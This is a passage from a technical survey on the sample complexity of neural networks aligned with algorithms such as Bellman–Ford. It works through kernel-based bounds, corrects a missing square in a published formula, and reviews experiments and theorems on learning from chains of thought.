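cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

The fraction (π − θ)/(2π) is the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. The kernel is 0.5 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Let H be the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and let y be the list of labels. The distance that the weights have to move to fit the labels is approximately

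B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y).

This distance is large when similar inputs have different labels. For two inputs 10 degrees apart, B² is about 57 if the labels are 1 and −1, and about 2 if both are 1. Arora and colleagues found that the same quantity clearly distinguishes correct from random labels on standard image datasets, and that it rises with the share of random labels much as the test error does.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new inputs is at most

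B·√(2/m)

plus a smaller term, where m is the number of training examples. To bring the main term down to ε, one needs m = 2B²/ε² examples. Here ε limits an average loss, not the share of inputs with a wrong output, though Markov's inequality connects the two.

The theory requires extremely wide networks. One of the convergence results that Arora and colleagues build on requires a width that grows like m⁶, where m is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, m⁶ is 10¹⁸, and other factors make the required width even larger. The bound on the number of examples doesn't depend on the width, but the proof doesn't cover networks of ordinary size.

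### The missing square

Arora and colleagues prove that B is at most 3R. The required number of examples depends on B², so the numerator should contain R², but the bound that Xu and colleagues print contains R. The original paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its example for linear functions includes the square but its examples for quadratic and cosine functions omit it.

A change of units confirms that R should be squared. Suppose a network predicts lengths in metres, and we convert both the labels and the allowed error to centimetres. The learning problem is the same, so the number of samples needed shouldn't change. But R and ε are now 100 times larger, so the main term in the printed formula, R/ε², falls by a factor of 100. The corrected term, R²/ε², stays the same.

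The correction does not change which of two functions has the larger bound if both have the same ε. It matters when the errors differ, which happens whenever a network adds up the outputs of a module.

### From modules to a whole network

Easy modules don't guarantee an accurate network, because each module receives the imperfect outputs of earlier ones. Xu and colleagues prove that an aligned network can learn g from M examples, with error O(ε) and failure probability O(δ), under three assumptions:

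- Sequential training: the modules train one after another. Each receives the outputs of the trained modules before it as inputs, but its labels are the correct results of its own step.
- Stability: if every training input of a module shifts by at most s, the outputs of the learned function shift by at most L₀·s.
- Lipschitz modules: if the input of a trained module shifts by s, its output shifts by at most L₁·s.

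In the shortest-path example, sequential training requires the correct distances after every round, as well as the final ones. These are intermediate labels.

The proof follows the error from one module to the next. The first module trains on correct inputs, so its error is at most ε. Every later module has three sources of error. Its input is wrong, which adds L₁ times the previous error. It also trained on wrong inputs, which adds L₀ times the previous error. Finally, it would have an error of up to ε even with perfect data. Together,

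error after module j + 1 ≤ (L₀ + L₁)·(error after module j) + ε.

Xu and colleagues treat the number of modules and the two constants as fixed and write the result as O(ε). Jegelka notes that this notation hides the Lipschitz constants, the number of modules and the size of the graph. The hidden factor can be very large. If L₀ and L₁ are both 1 and no outputs are added together, the bounds are ε, 3ε, 7ε and so on, or

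(2ⁿ − 1)·ε after n modules.

After ten modules, the error bound is 1,023ε. To guarantee a final error of 0.05, each module needs an error of about 0.00005. Since the sample bound for a module grows like 1/ε², reaching that error takes about a million times as many examples as reaching 0.05. If the constants are both 2, the factor multiplying ε after ten modules is 349,525. If they add up to 1/2, the factor stays below 2 however many modules there are.

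The error bound grows faster when modules add up outputs. With both constants equal to 1 and ten outputs in each sum, the bound on a module's error is 21ε for the second module and 421ε for the third. Another advantage of the minimum for Bellman–Ford is that it does not increase the error. If every candidate distance is within 1 km of its correct value, the smallest candidate is within 1 km of the correct minimum.

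The true error may be much smaller than these bounds. Suppose the first module's distances are always 6 km too long. The second module trains on these distances with correct labels, so it can learn to subtract 6 km, and the error disappears. The proof counts the wrong input and the adjusted module as two separate errors and adds them.

The proof also has a gap. The stability assumption limits the effect of the largest shift among all the training inputs, but the proof allows for only three bad events at each step. If the first module is inaccurate on 1 per cent of inputs, the chance that 1,000 independent training inputs include none of them is about 4 in 100,000, so the second module will almost certainly train on some badly wrong inputs.

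Modules that fit their training labels exactly would avoid this problem. Gradient descent on the very wide networks in Arora and colleagues' theory can bring the training error as close to zero as desired, though Xu and colleagues don't use this fact. Each module then gives the next one correct values on the training inputs, and the L₀ term vanishes. With L₁ = 1, the error after ten modules is at most 10ε instead of 1,023ε.

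### Training without intermediate labels

Intermediate labels are usually unavailable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the analysis of end-to-end training, which uses only the final labels, to future work. This training doesn't force a module to learn its intended step. For example, one module could double every distance and the next could halve it, and the final answers would still be correct. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the algorithmic alignment gap, in which the architecture matches an algorithm but the trained weights need not carry it out.

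*Graph Neural Tangent Kernel* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2019) avoids intermediate labels by analysing an entire graph network with a kernel. Its guarantee covers an infinitely wide network with a single round. The target must be a sum over the nodes, where each node contributes a polynomial of its own and its neighbours' combined features. Bellman–Ford with several rounds doesn't have this form.

Their bound also grows with the size of the graph. According to Jegelka, one of its factors, the sum of the kernel's diagonal entries, can grow with the square of the number of nodes. If the rest of the bound stays the same, doubling the number of nodes can quadruple the number of examples. Analysing the modules separately gives the same growth. If a module's errors add up over V nodes, each error has to be V times smaller, which multiplies the 1/ε² term in the bound by V².

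Both approaches assume that new inputs come from the training distribution. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, note that existing analyses, including those based on alignment, give little information about larger or differently structured graphs. They prove guarantees for graphs of any size by choosing the training examples so that every possible input is close to one of them. Suppose that, between any two inputs, neither the target nor the learned function changes by more than the distance between those inputs. If a new input is at most 0.02 from the nearest training example, and the network fits that example to within 0.01, the error on the new input is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05.

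Under the distance used here, graphs of very different sizes can be close. The theorem also requires that networks with a limited rate of change can approximate the target. The researcher selects the examples, whereas PAC learning assumes they are drawn at random, so their number is not a sample complexity in the PAC sense.

A few small graphs can be enough for a network to learn shortest paths. *MINAR* (2026) describes a training set of graphs with at most six nodes, taken from an earlier result for networks that take minimums and train with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. Such a network has to implement Bellman–Ford if it fits this set well enough.

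The proof in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) uses training values at least 2 apart. If the error on each is below 1, the network can't give the same output for two of them, so its output must depend on its input values. Wittig and colleagues extend this result to a penalty that gradient descent can minimise directly.

### The sum of squared differences, with ten objects

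Xu and colleagues use their theory to compare an MLP with a one-round graph network on a target function, the sum of (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² over all pairs of ℓ objects. They conclude that the bound for the MLP is larger by a factor of order ℓ², or 100 for ten objects. Working through a numerical example, which they don't do, shows that this conclusion depends on which errors we compare.

Suppose each object is a single number. The graph network's module has to learn (x − y)², which has β = (1, −1) and p = 2, so R = 2 × 2 = 4. The MLP has to learn the whole sum over 100 ordered pairs. Ten of these pair an object with itself and contribute nothing, and the other 90 contribute 4 each, so R = 360. No other way of writing the sum as weighted squares gives a smaller R. If the module and the MLP are allowed the same error, the printed formula favours the graph network by a factor of 90.

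But the two errors affect the final answer differently. The MLP's output is the final answer, while the graph network adds up 90 outputs of its module. If each is off by ε, the total can be off by 90ε. Some of these errors may cancel, but because the same module makes all of them, they may also all be in the same direction. Xu and colleagues argue that the MLP incurs the same accumulated error, so they leave this error out of the comparison. However, the MLP's bound already applies to the whole sum.

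Let E be the allowed error in the final sum. The module then needs an error of at most E/90, which multiplies its bound by 8,100. The printed formula gives 4 × 8,100 = 32,400 for the graph network and 360 for the MLP, both divided by E², so the MLP's bound is 90 times smaller. With the missing square restored, the numerators are 4² × 8,100 = 129,600 for the graph network and 360² = 129,600 for the MLP, so the main terms are equal.

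Two further corrections favour the graph network. First, Arora and colleagues assume that every input has length 1. Suppose the list of ten numbers has length 1 and all ten have the same absolute value. Each pair then has length √0.2, or about 0.45. Multiplying the pair by √5 brings its length to 1, and the module must then learn one fifth of the squared difference. This lowers R from 4 to 0.8 and the graph network's main term from 129,600 to 5,184, which is 1/25 of the MLP's.

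Equally large numbers are a special case, although objects described by vectors of equal length, such as points on a circle, give the same ratio. If two of the ten numbers can account for almost all of the list's length, some pairs already have a length close to 1. Those pairs then can't be scaled up, and the factor of 25 disappears.

Second, each set of ten objects contains many pairs that can train the module. If the objects are independent, five pairs that share no objects are independent examples, so the number of sets needed falls by a factor of five. Counting all 90 ordered pairs would reduce it further, but the theorem requires independent examples, and overlapping pairs are not independent.

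| What the comparison uses | MLP | Graph network | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula, equal error per learned function | 360 | 4 | Graph network, 90 to 1 |
| Printed formula, equal error in the sum | 360 | 32,400 | MLP, 90 to 1 |
| Square restored, equal error in the sum | 129,600 | 129,600 | Neither |
| Also with equal-length pairs rescaled | 129,600 | 5,184 | Graph network, 25 to 1 |
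| Also with five independent pairs per set | 129,600 | 1,037 | Graph network, 125 to 1 |

The figures include only the main terms, leaving out the common constant and the division by the squared error. In the last row, the graph network gets the correct squared difference for every pair it trains on, while the MLP gets only a single total for the whole set. Part of the graph network's advantage therefore comes from the additional labels rather than the architecture.

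### Upper bounds and the true ranking

Even the corrected figures are only upper bounds, so Jegelka describes the result as a gap "in upper bounds". As with hypothesis classes, the larger bound may just be the looser one.

These bounds can be very loose. For the addition of two numbers, the corrected main term, including constants, is 18R²/ε² = 36/ε², which is 14,400 examples at ε = 0.05. A learner that assumes the target is a weighted sum of the two numbers needs only two examples to find both weights exactly, if the labels have no noise and the two input pairs are not multiples of each other.

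Counting unknowns in the same way gives a different comparison for the sum of squared differences. A learner that assumes the answer is a quadratic formula in the ten numbers, with only squares and products of two numbers, has 55 coefficients to find and needs 55 examples in general position. If it instead assumes that the answer is a sum over pairs, with the same quadratic formula for each pair, the total depends on only two unknown coefficients, one for the sum of the squares and one for the sum of the products. Two sets with their final totals are then enough, without any intermediate labels.

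Sharing one formula across all pairs therefore reduces the number of examples these learners need by a factor of 27.5. But neither learner is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so this doesn't establish the sample complexity of an MLP or a graph network.

The rotation argument that separates fully connected from convolutional networks is a natural candidate for a lower bound on the MLP's sample complexity, but it can't produce a gap of order ℓ² here. For ten numbers, the target equals

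20·(‖X‖² − (u·X)²),

where u is the direction in which all ten coordinates are equal. A rotation changes only u. A learner that knows this form can subtract 20‖X‖² from each label, which leaves a multiple of the squared position along one hidden direction. For independent normal inputs, this has information exponent 2, so one-pass gradient descent can find the direction from a number of examples roughly proportional to ℓ. The rotated versions of the target are therefore too easy as a class to force any learner to use ℓ² examples.

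## Does easy learning of the parts make the whole easy to learn?

The guarantee for algorithmically aligned networks assumes that every module trains on the correct results of its own step. Most networks train only on final answers, so researchers need experiments to find out whether modules that are easy to learn make the whole task easy to learn.

### Four tasks with known algorithms

Xu and colleagues trained networks on four tasks, using only final answers as labels. They tuned every network until it fitted its training set perfectly, so differences in test accuracy reflect how well the networks handle new inputs.

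| Task | Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in value among 25 treasures | 50,000 | MLP 9%, Deep Sets 96% |
| Colours of the two treasures furthest apart | 60,000 | Deep Sets 21%, graph networks above 90% |
| Lowest cost of defeating a given monster | 200,000 | Graph network 94% with four rounds, 95% with seven |
| Whether some of six numbers add up to zero | 40,000 | Network built on exhaustive search 98% |

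The MLP's 9 per cent accuracy is no better than a fixed guess. The treasures have whole-number values from 0 to 100, and with 25 of them the largest difference is usually 90 or more. Always answering 97 would be right about 9.3 per cent of the time. Deep Sets do much better because they apply the same module to each treasure separately, and a sum of steep exponentials can then approximate the maximum and minimum.

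Finding the two treasures furthest apart requires comparing pairs, which suits a graph network but not Deep Sets. Always guessing the same answer would be right at most about 5.6 per cent of the time, so Deep Sets learned something about this task, but far less than the graph networks.

The monster game is a shortest-path problem in which the network also has to learn the cost of each step. Bellman–Ford would need seven rounds, but a network with four rounds did almost as well as one with seven. Xu and colleagues explain this with a faster algorithm that searches from both ends and joins the two halves in the middle. This is plausible, but they found the explanation after seeing the result, and they report no test of whether the trained network works this way.

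For the last task, Xu and colleagues built a network that applies the same module to each of the 63 non-empty selections of the six numbers and takes the maximum of the outputs. The module only has to learn whether a selection adds up to zero. The other networks also had to learn the search, which explains their much worse results better than the NP-hardness that Xu and colleagues cite. NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows with the number of inputs, and six numbers allow only 63 selections. The computation this design needs also grows quickly, since 20 numbers have more than a million selections.

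### The sorted treasures

In the most informative control, an MLP received the same treasures sorted by value and reached perfect test accuracy. Comparing an MLP with Deep Sets changes several things at once, including the number of weights and which of them the network shares, but sorting changes only the order of the inputs. Neither the labels, the number of examples nor the type of network can therefore explain the 9 per cent on its own.

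After sorting, the answer is always the last value minus the first, and all 50,000 examples train this one subtraction. Without sorting, the largest and smallest values can occupy any of 600 ordered pairs of positions. An MLP has separate weights for each position, and it gets an average of only about 83 examples per pair.

This result supports the idea that the loop over the treasures is what makes the task hard. But sorting is part of the algorithm, and the researchers did it for the network, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could easily learn to sort.

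### Accuracy at one training size

These accuracies don't give the sample complexity. An accuracy of 9 per cent means that 50,000 examples are too few for the MLP, but the MLP could need 100,000 or 100 million. The graph network with four rounds was wrong in 6 per cent of test games after training on 200,000 examples, so even this well-aligned network probably needs more to reach ε = 0.05.

The learning curves for the monster game are more informative because they show that the graph network improved much faster with more data than Deep Sets did, so a little more data probably wouldn't close the gap. But a flat curve may not stay flat, as the sudden rises in accuracy on parity show.

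### Targets with a hidden computation graph

The evidence in 2020 came from tasks for which researchers knew a suitable algorithm and could choose or build a network to match it. A harder test is whether a network can benefit from easy parts when it must also learn how to combine them.

In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) generated targets by connecting small random functions in a graph. Most targets have eight inputs and consist of functions with two inputs each. For example, in a tree, four functions combine the inputs in pairs, two more combine those four results, and one combines the last two. The network trains only on the inputs and the final output, with a little noise added.

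Error here is the average squared error divided by the variance of the target, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The parts are easy by this measure. A network with a single layer of eight units, trained on one two-input function alone, had a median error below 0.01, although it had 65,536 noise-free examples to learn from.

They compared three kinds of network with the same number of units:

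- A dense network has all possible connections between neighbouring layers.
- A network with the true wiring has only the connections that match the target's graph.
- A network with learned wiring gives each unit a position in three-dimensional space and connects units in neighbouring layers only if they are close together. Training moves two connected units closer if a stronger connection would reduce the error, and apart if a weaker one would.

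The table gives the error averaged over training sets from 512 to 32,768 examples, with each doubling counted equally. The "product" functions are half sums and half products of sine waves. The "wave" functions are sums of sine waves whose inputs are weighted sums of the function's inputs.

| Target | Dense | Learned wiring | True wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs, added up (product) | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
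| Graph that reuses intermediate results (product) | 0.271 | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Tree (product) | 0.633 | 0.508 | 0.388 |
| Tree (wave) | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| One function of all eight inputs (wave) | 0.066 | 0.085 | – |

The wiring strongly affects the error. On every target made of two-input functions, the error was lowest with the true wiring, higher with learned wiring, and higher still with the dense network. On the product tree, learned wiring closed about half the gap between the dense network and the true wiring. On 32 further targets with randomly chosen graphs, it reduced the average error by 27 per cent compared with the dense network.

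The whole can be hard to learn even when the parts are easy and the wiring is right. The four separate pairs and the product tree use functions from the same family, yet with the true wiring the average error is 0.003 for the pairs and 0.388 for the tree. The tree has seven functions and the pairs have four, a difference too small to explain the gap in error.

The definition of algorithmic alignment does not capture this difference. It multiplies the number of modules by the sample complexity of the hardest one. The product tree and the graph that reuses results both have seven two-input functions from the same family, so they get roughly the same value. With the true wiring, however, the tree's error is about nine times as large. Zhou and colleagues caution that the two graphs differ in depth as well as reuse, so the comparison can't identify a single cause. Depth is a likely cause, because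 a function at the bottom of the tree affects the final output only through two further functions, and without intermediate labels the network gets only an indirect signal about that function.

The type of function matters too. Both kinds of two-input function are easy to learn alone, but a dense network's error is nine times as high on the product tree as on the wave tree.

Dense networks had a lower error than networks with learned wiring (0.066 against 0.085) on the function that combines all eight inputs at once. This function has no small parts that learning the wiring could reveal, so removing connections only makes it harder to learn. When Zhou and colleagues added 24 irrelevant inputs, the networks with learned wiring did better, probably because they can disconnect those inputs.

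Networks with a fixed random set of connections did worse than networks with learned connections on the targets with small parts, so having fewer connections isn't enough by itself. The learned connections also partly matched the target's graph. On the product tree, about 68 per cent of the dependencies that Zhou and colleagues extracted from the network were in the target, and these made up about 58 per cent of the target's dependencies. They used the target's intermediate values to match groups of units to its functions, so they did not recover the graph from the network alone.

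The method also worked outside these artificial targets. Networks with learned wiring had lower error than a dense network on 16 of 17 tasks that involve predicting the motion of simulated objects, such as pendulums and robots.

These figures are averages over many training sizes, not sample complexities. They also leave out the 4,096 validation examples that Zhou and colleagues used to choose each network's settings, eight times as many examples as in the smallest training set.

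### Modular networks and hierarchical data

In theory, matching a network to a task's parts can help much more than it did in these experiments. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses tasks that consist of separate modules. In its model, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the task's dimension for an ordinary network, but doesn't depend on the dimension for a modular one. The paper also introduces a training rule for modular networks to gain this advantage in practice.

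The random hierarchy model is a simple way to study data with several levels of structure. It generates each input from the top down. The label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels, much as a grammar expands a sentence into phrases and then words. Every symbol has m possible expansions.

According to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), earlier experiments and informal arguments led researchers to conjecture that the sample complexity grows like

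mᴸ for a deep network, and m^(sᴸ) for a shallow one.

With m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3, each input has eight symbols, and the two expressions equal 1,000 and 100 million. A deep network can learn the rules of one level and use them to simplify the next, while a shallow network must handle combinations of all eight symbols at once.

The same paper warns that, without a further condition on the data, a hierarchical function can be difficult to learn even for a deep network. Even in the favourable case, each additional level multiplies the number of examples by m. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) discusses whether other training signals could avoid this. It notes that CLAPP, a method that trains without passing errors backwards through the network, learned the hierarchy from about mᴸ examples, as supervised training does. It is an open question whether the original version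 of CLAPP could learn the rules from only m³ examples, which at m = 10 and L = 5 would be 1,000 instead of 100,000.

### Algorithms that networks can represent but don't learn

A network may fail to learn an algorithm even if suitable weights exist. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) demonstrates this with neural compilation, which translates an algorithm into a network's weights without training. The paper uses graph attention networks, in which each node can take more information from some neighbours than from others.

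The compiled networks run Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search exactly. Breadth-first search explores a graph in layers, starting with all the neighbours of the first node. The smallest Bellman–Ford network has about 500 weights and stores four numbers for each node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path and its own label.

Saldyt and Kambhampati then trained ordinary networks of the same type on small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Their experiments included depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back.

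| Algorithm | Average accuracy on larger graphs |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 95% |
| Bellman–Ford | 87% |
| Depth-first search | 12% |

They suggest that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms whose steps can happen in parallel. Breadth-first search can process many nodes at once, while depth-first search seems to require one step after another. To test whether record length explained the difference, they trained a model on breadth-first search records that listed one neighbour at a time, making them about as long as the depth-first search records. Accuracy was still 93 per cent. Simplifying the depth-first search records didn't help.

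These results are about a change of distribution more than sample complexity. The network scored about 99 per cent on all three algorithms when the graphs were the same sizes as those used in training. PAC learning assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution, so by that standard the network learned depth-first search. The function it learned agrees with the algorithm on small graphs but not on larger ones.

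Compiling the algorithms also showed that a standard graph attention network has no natural way to add the length of a road to a stored distance. The length affects the attention weight on a neighbouring node instead. Saldyt and Kambhampati had to modify the architecture to support this addition before they could compile Bellman–Ford. So a network can have the same loops as an algorithm and still lack a good way to carry out one of its steps.

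### Learning from chains of steps

Parity is an extreme example of a hard target with easy parts. A tree of two-bit parities, each with only four possible inputs, can compute the parity of any number of bits. The whole is hard for gradient descent because the final label is uncorrelated with the intermediate results. Labels for the intermediate steps would remove this difficulty.

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study learning in a setting modelled on large language models. A rule reads a string of symbols, initially the prompt, and outputs the next symbol. The process adds this symbol to the string and applies the same rule again, for T steps. The last symbol is the answer, and all T symbols together form the chain of thought. The learner knows a class that contains the rule. It trains either on complete chains or only on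 prompts and final answers.

A small example shows how much the chain can help. Suppose each rule in the class has its own secret string of 1,000 bits. The prompt is a number i from 1 to 1,000. For every prompt, the rule outputs the whole string and then repeats its i-th bit as the answer.

A learner that gets complete chains needs only one example, because every chain contains the whole secret. If it gets only final answers, each example reveals one bit of the secret, and it needs about 2,300 examples to bring its average error down to 5 per cent when all prompts are equally likely. The class of one-step rules has VC dimension 1, but the class of functions from prompts to final answers has VC dimension 1,000.

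Joshi and colleagues prove that this is close to the worst case. When the symbols are binary and the class of one-step rules has VC dimension d, the VC dimension for final answers is at most of order dT. For some classes, every learner given fewer than dT/2 examples has an error of at least 1/4 on some target, with probability at least 0.8.

The difference comes from how many strings the rule might have to process. In m complete chains, the learner sees all mT strings to which the rule was applied. A class of VC dimension d can label these in at most (emT/d)ᵈ ways, the logarithm of which grows like d·log T. If the learner sees only the answers, the hidden steps after each prompt could follow any of about 2ᵀ paths. Replacing T with 2ᵀ in the formula makes the logarithm grow like dT.

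Final answers can be more informative than this. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of examples needed when learning from final answers alone can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Joshi and colleagues also point out that the bound for finite classes applies to both final answers and complete chains, whatever the value of T. In the secret-string example with ε = δ = 0.05, this bound is about 14,000 examples in both cases, although one complete chain is enough.

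### Why the length of the chain drops out

In July 2026, a new theorem settled how the sample complexity grows when the learner gets every step. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved that the number of examples needed to learn whole chains is at most of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the DS dimension of the class of one-step rules, which equals the VC dimension when there are only two symbols. The length of the chain doesn't appear. The result holds even though a single wrong step makes the whole chain count as wrong. No general bound of this kind can be better, because a chain of length one is an ordinary learning problem with the same rate.

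This is surprising because small errors seem to add up. If a rule had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step, it would make at least one mistake in about 63 per cent of chains with 1,000 steps. But a single training chain of that length would also have about a 63 per cent chance of exposing the rule as wrong, and this chance increases with the length of the chain.

For a finite class of rules, the usual sample complexity bound holds however long the chains are. This is because each training chain has a probability greater than ε of ruling out any given rule that fails somewhere in more than a fraction ε of chains.

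Infinite classes are harder because different rules can fail at different steps. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) address this with a voting argument in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. Suppose we train many rules on separate random samples, and each rule reproduces every chain in its own sample. Each prompt has a step where such rules fail most often. That step doesn't depend on any particular sample, so predicting the output there is an ordinary one-step problem, and most of the rules get it right on most prompts. They fail no more often at the other steps, so a majority vote at every step gets the whole chain right on most prompts, even if each rule in the vote fails at some step.

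A single rule has to be right at every step. Li proved that for some classes, a learner that chooses badly among the rules that fit all the training chains needs a number of examples that grows like log T, where T is the number of steps.

| Training labels and learner | Growth with T in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | T |
| All steps, any one rule that fits them | log T |
| All steps, best learner | none |

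Li's own learner is impractical because, for each new prompt, it has to consider all the chains that any rule in the class could produce on that prompt and the training prompts. Altabaa and colleagues instead use bagging and take a majority vote of the rules at each step. With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, 16 rules are enough. For two symbols, bagging achieves the optimal growth rate, and for larger finite sets it is within a factor of the logarithm of the number of symbols. The method still requires finding a rule that fits every step of the training chains, which may be hard for some classes.

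The theorem depends on using the same rule at every step. Joshi and colleagues point out that if each step has its own rule, the sample complexity must grow linearly with T, even when all the steps have labels. Reusing a module improves algorithmic alignment for a similar reason.

The result looks very different from the alignment guarantee, whose error bound can reach 1,023ε after ten modules. This is partly because Li measures error on the whole chain from the start, rather than separately for each step. The learner also trains on the correct earlier steps, and each symbol is either exactly right or wrong, so small numerical errors can't build up.

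### Saving examples and saving computation

Intermediate labels may reduce computing time much more than the number of examples. Joshi and colleagues show this for linear thresholds, where the next bit depends on whether a weighted sum of the last d bits is high enough. Only finitely many such rules exist on d bits, so about d² examples are enough to learn from final answers alone, however long the chain is. It isn't known whether training on complete chains reduces the number of examples needed at all.

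The difference in computing time is clearer. A learner given complete chains can treat each step as a linear inequality in the unknown weights and solve all the inequalities in polynomial time by linear programming. Under a standard assumption that certain circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time learner exists when only the final answers are given.

The parity of five hidden bits out of 100 is a numerical example of this. Suppose each training chain gives the running parity: the first hidden bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on. Comparing two neighbouring steps reveals the value of the newly added bit. For each of the five steps, the learner must find which of the 100 positions always has that value, and a wrong position matches it on each random example with probability 1/2. After 14 examples, the chance that any of the 495 wrong candidates (99 for each step) has matched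 every time is below 5 per cent.

Exhaustive search can identify the hidden bits from 31 examples with only their final labels. The chains therefore reduce the number of examples by about half, but they replace a search through 75 million subsets with 500 simple comparisons. They also help methods that learn from averages, because each step has a strong correlation they can detect.

Several papers prove similar results for neural networks. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that without intermediate labels, exponentially small errors in the gradient can prevent a gradient method from learning parity in polynomially many steps, even if the sample is exponentially large. With a chain of thought, a transformer can learn parity efficiently. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), the attention layer learns to pick out the hidden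 bits. The same paper cites an earlier proof that recurrent networks can learn parity from polynomially many examples when the training data breaks the problem into subtasks.

These results mostly concern parities of a hidden subset of bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers the parity of all the bits and derives a much better learning bound with a chain of thought than without one. The weaker bound doesn't by itself prove that learning without the chain needs more examples.

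### Intermediate labels in practice

Intermediate labels have helped less in experiments with classical algorithms. The CLRS benchmark contains 30 algorithms, including sorting and graph search, and provides records of their intermediate steps, called hints. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that training with hints mostly reduced accuracy on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) reported that models trained without hints were competitive with the best methods that used them.

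Saldyt and Kambhampati found much the same. Without records of the intermediate steps, average accuracy on larger graphs was 99 per cent for breadth-first search, 90 per cent for Bellman–Ford and 16 per cent for depth-first search. Each figure is about four percentage points higher than with the records. The comparison isn't exact, because the averages with records include networks trained under slightly different settings.

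This is consistent with the theorems on chains of thought, which guarantee accuracy only on the training distribution. The benchmark tests use larger or otherwise different inputs, where a network can fail even after learning the training distribution well.

Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks may also fail to meet a condition of the theorems. Altabaa and colleagues' method requires rules that reproduce every step of every training chain, but these networks predicted only the early steps well, even though they had trained on all of them. If the same is true on the training graphs, the networks reached many correct answers without following the steps in their labels, and the guarantee does not cover them.
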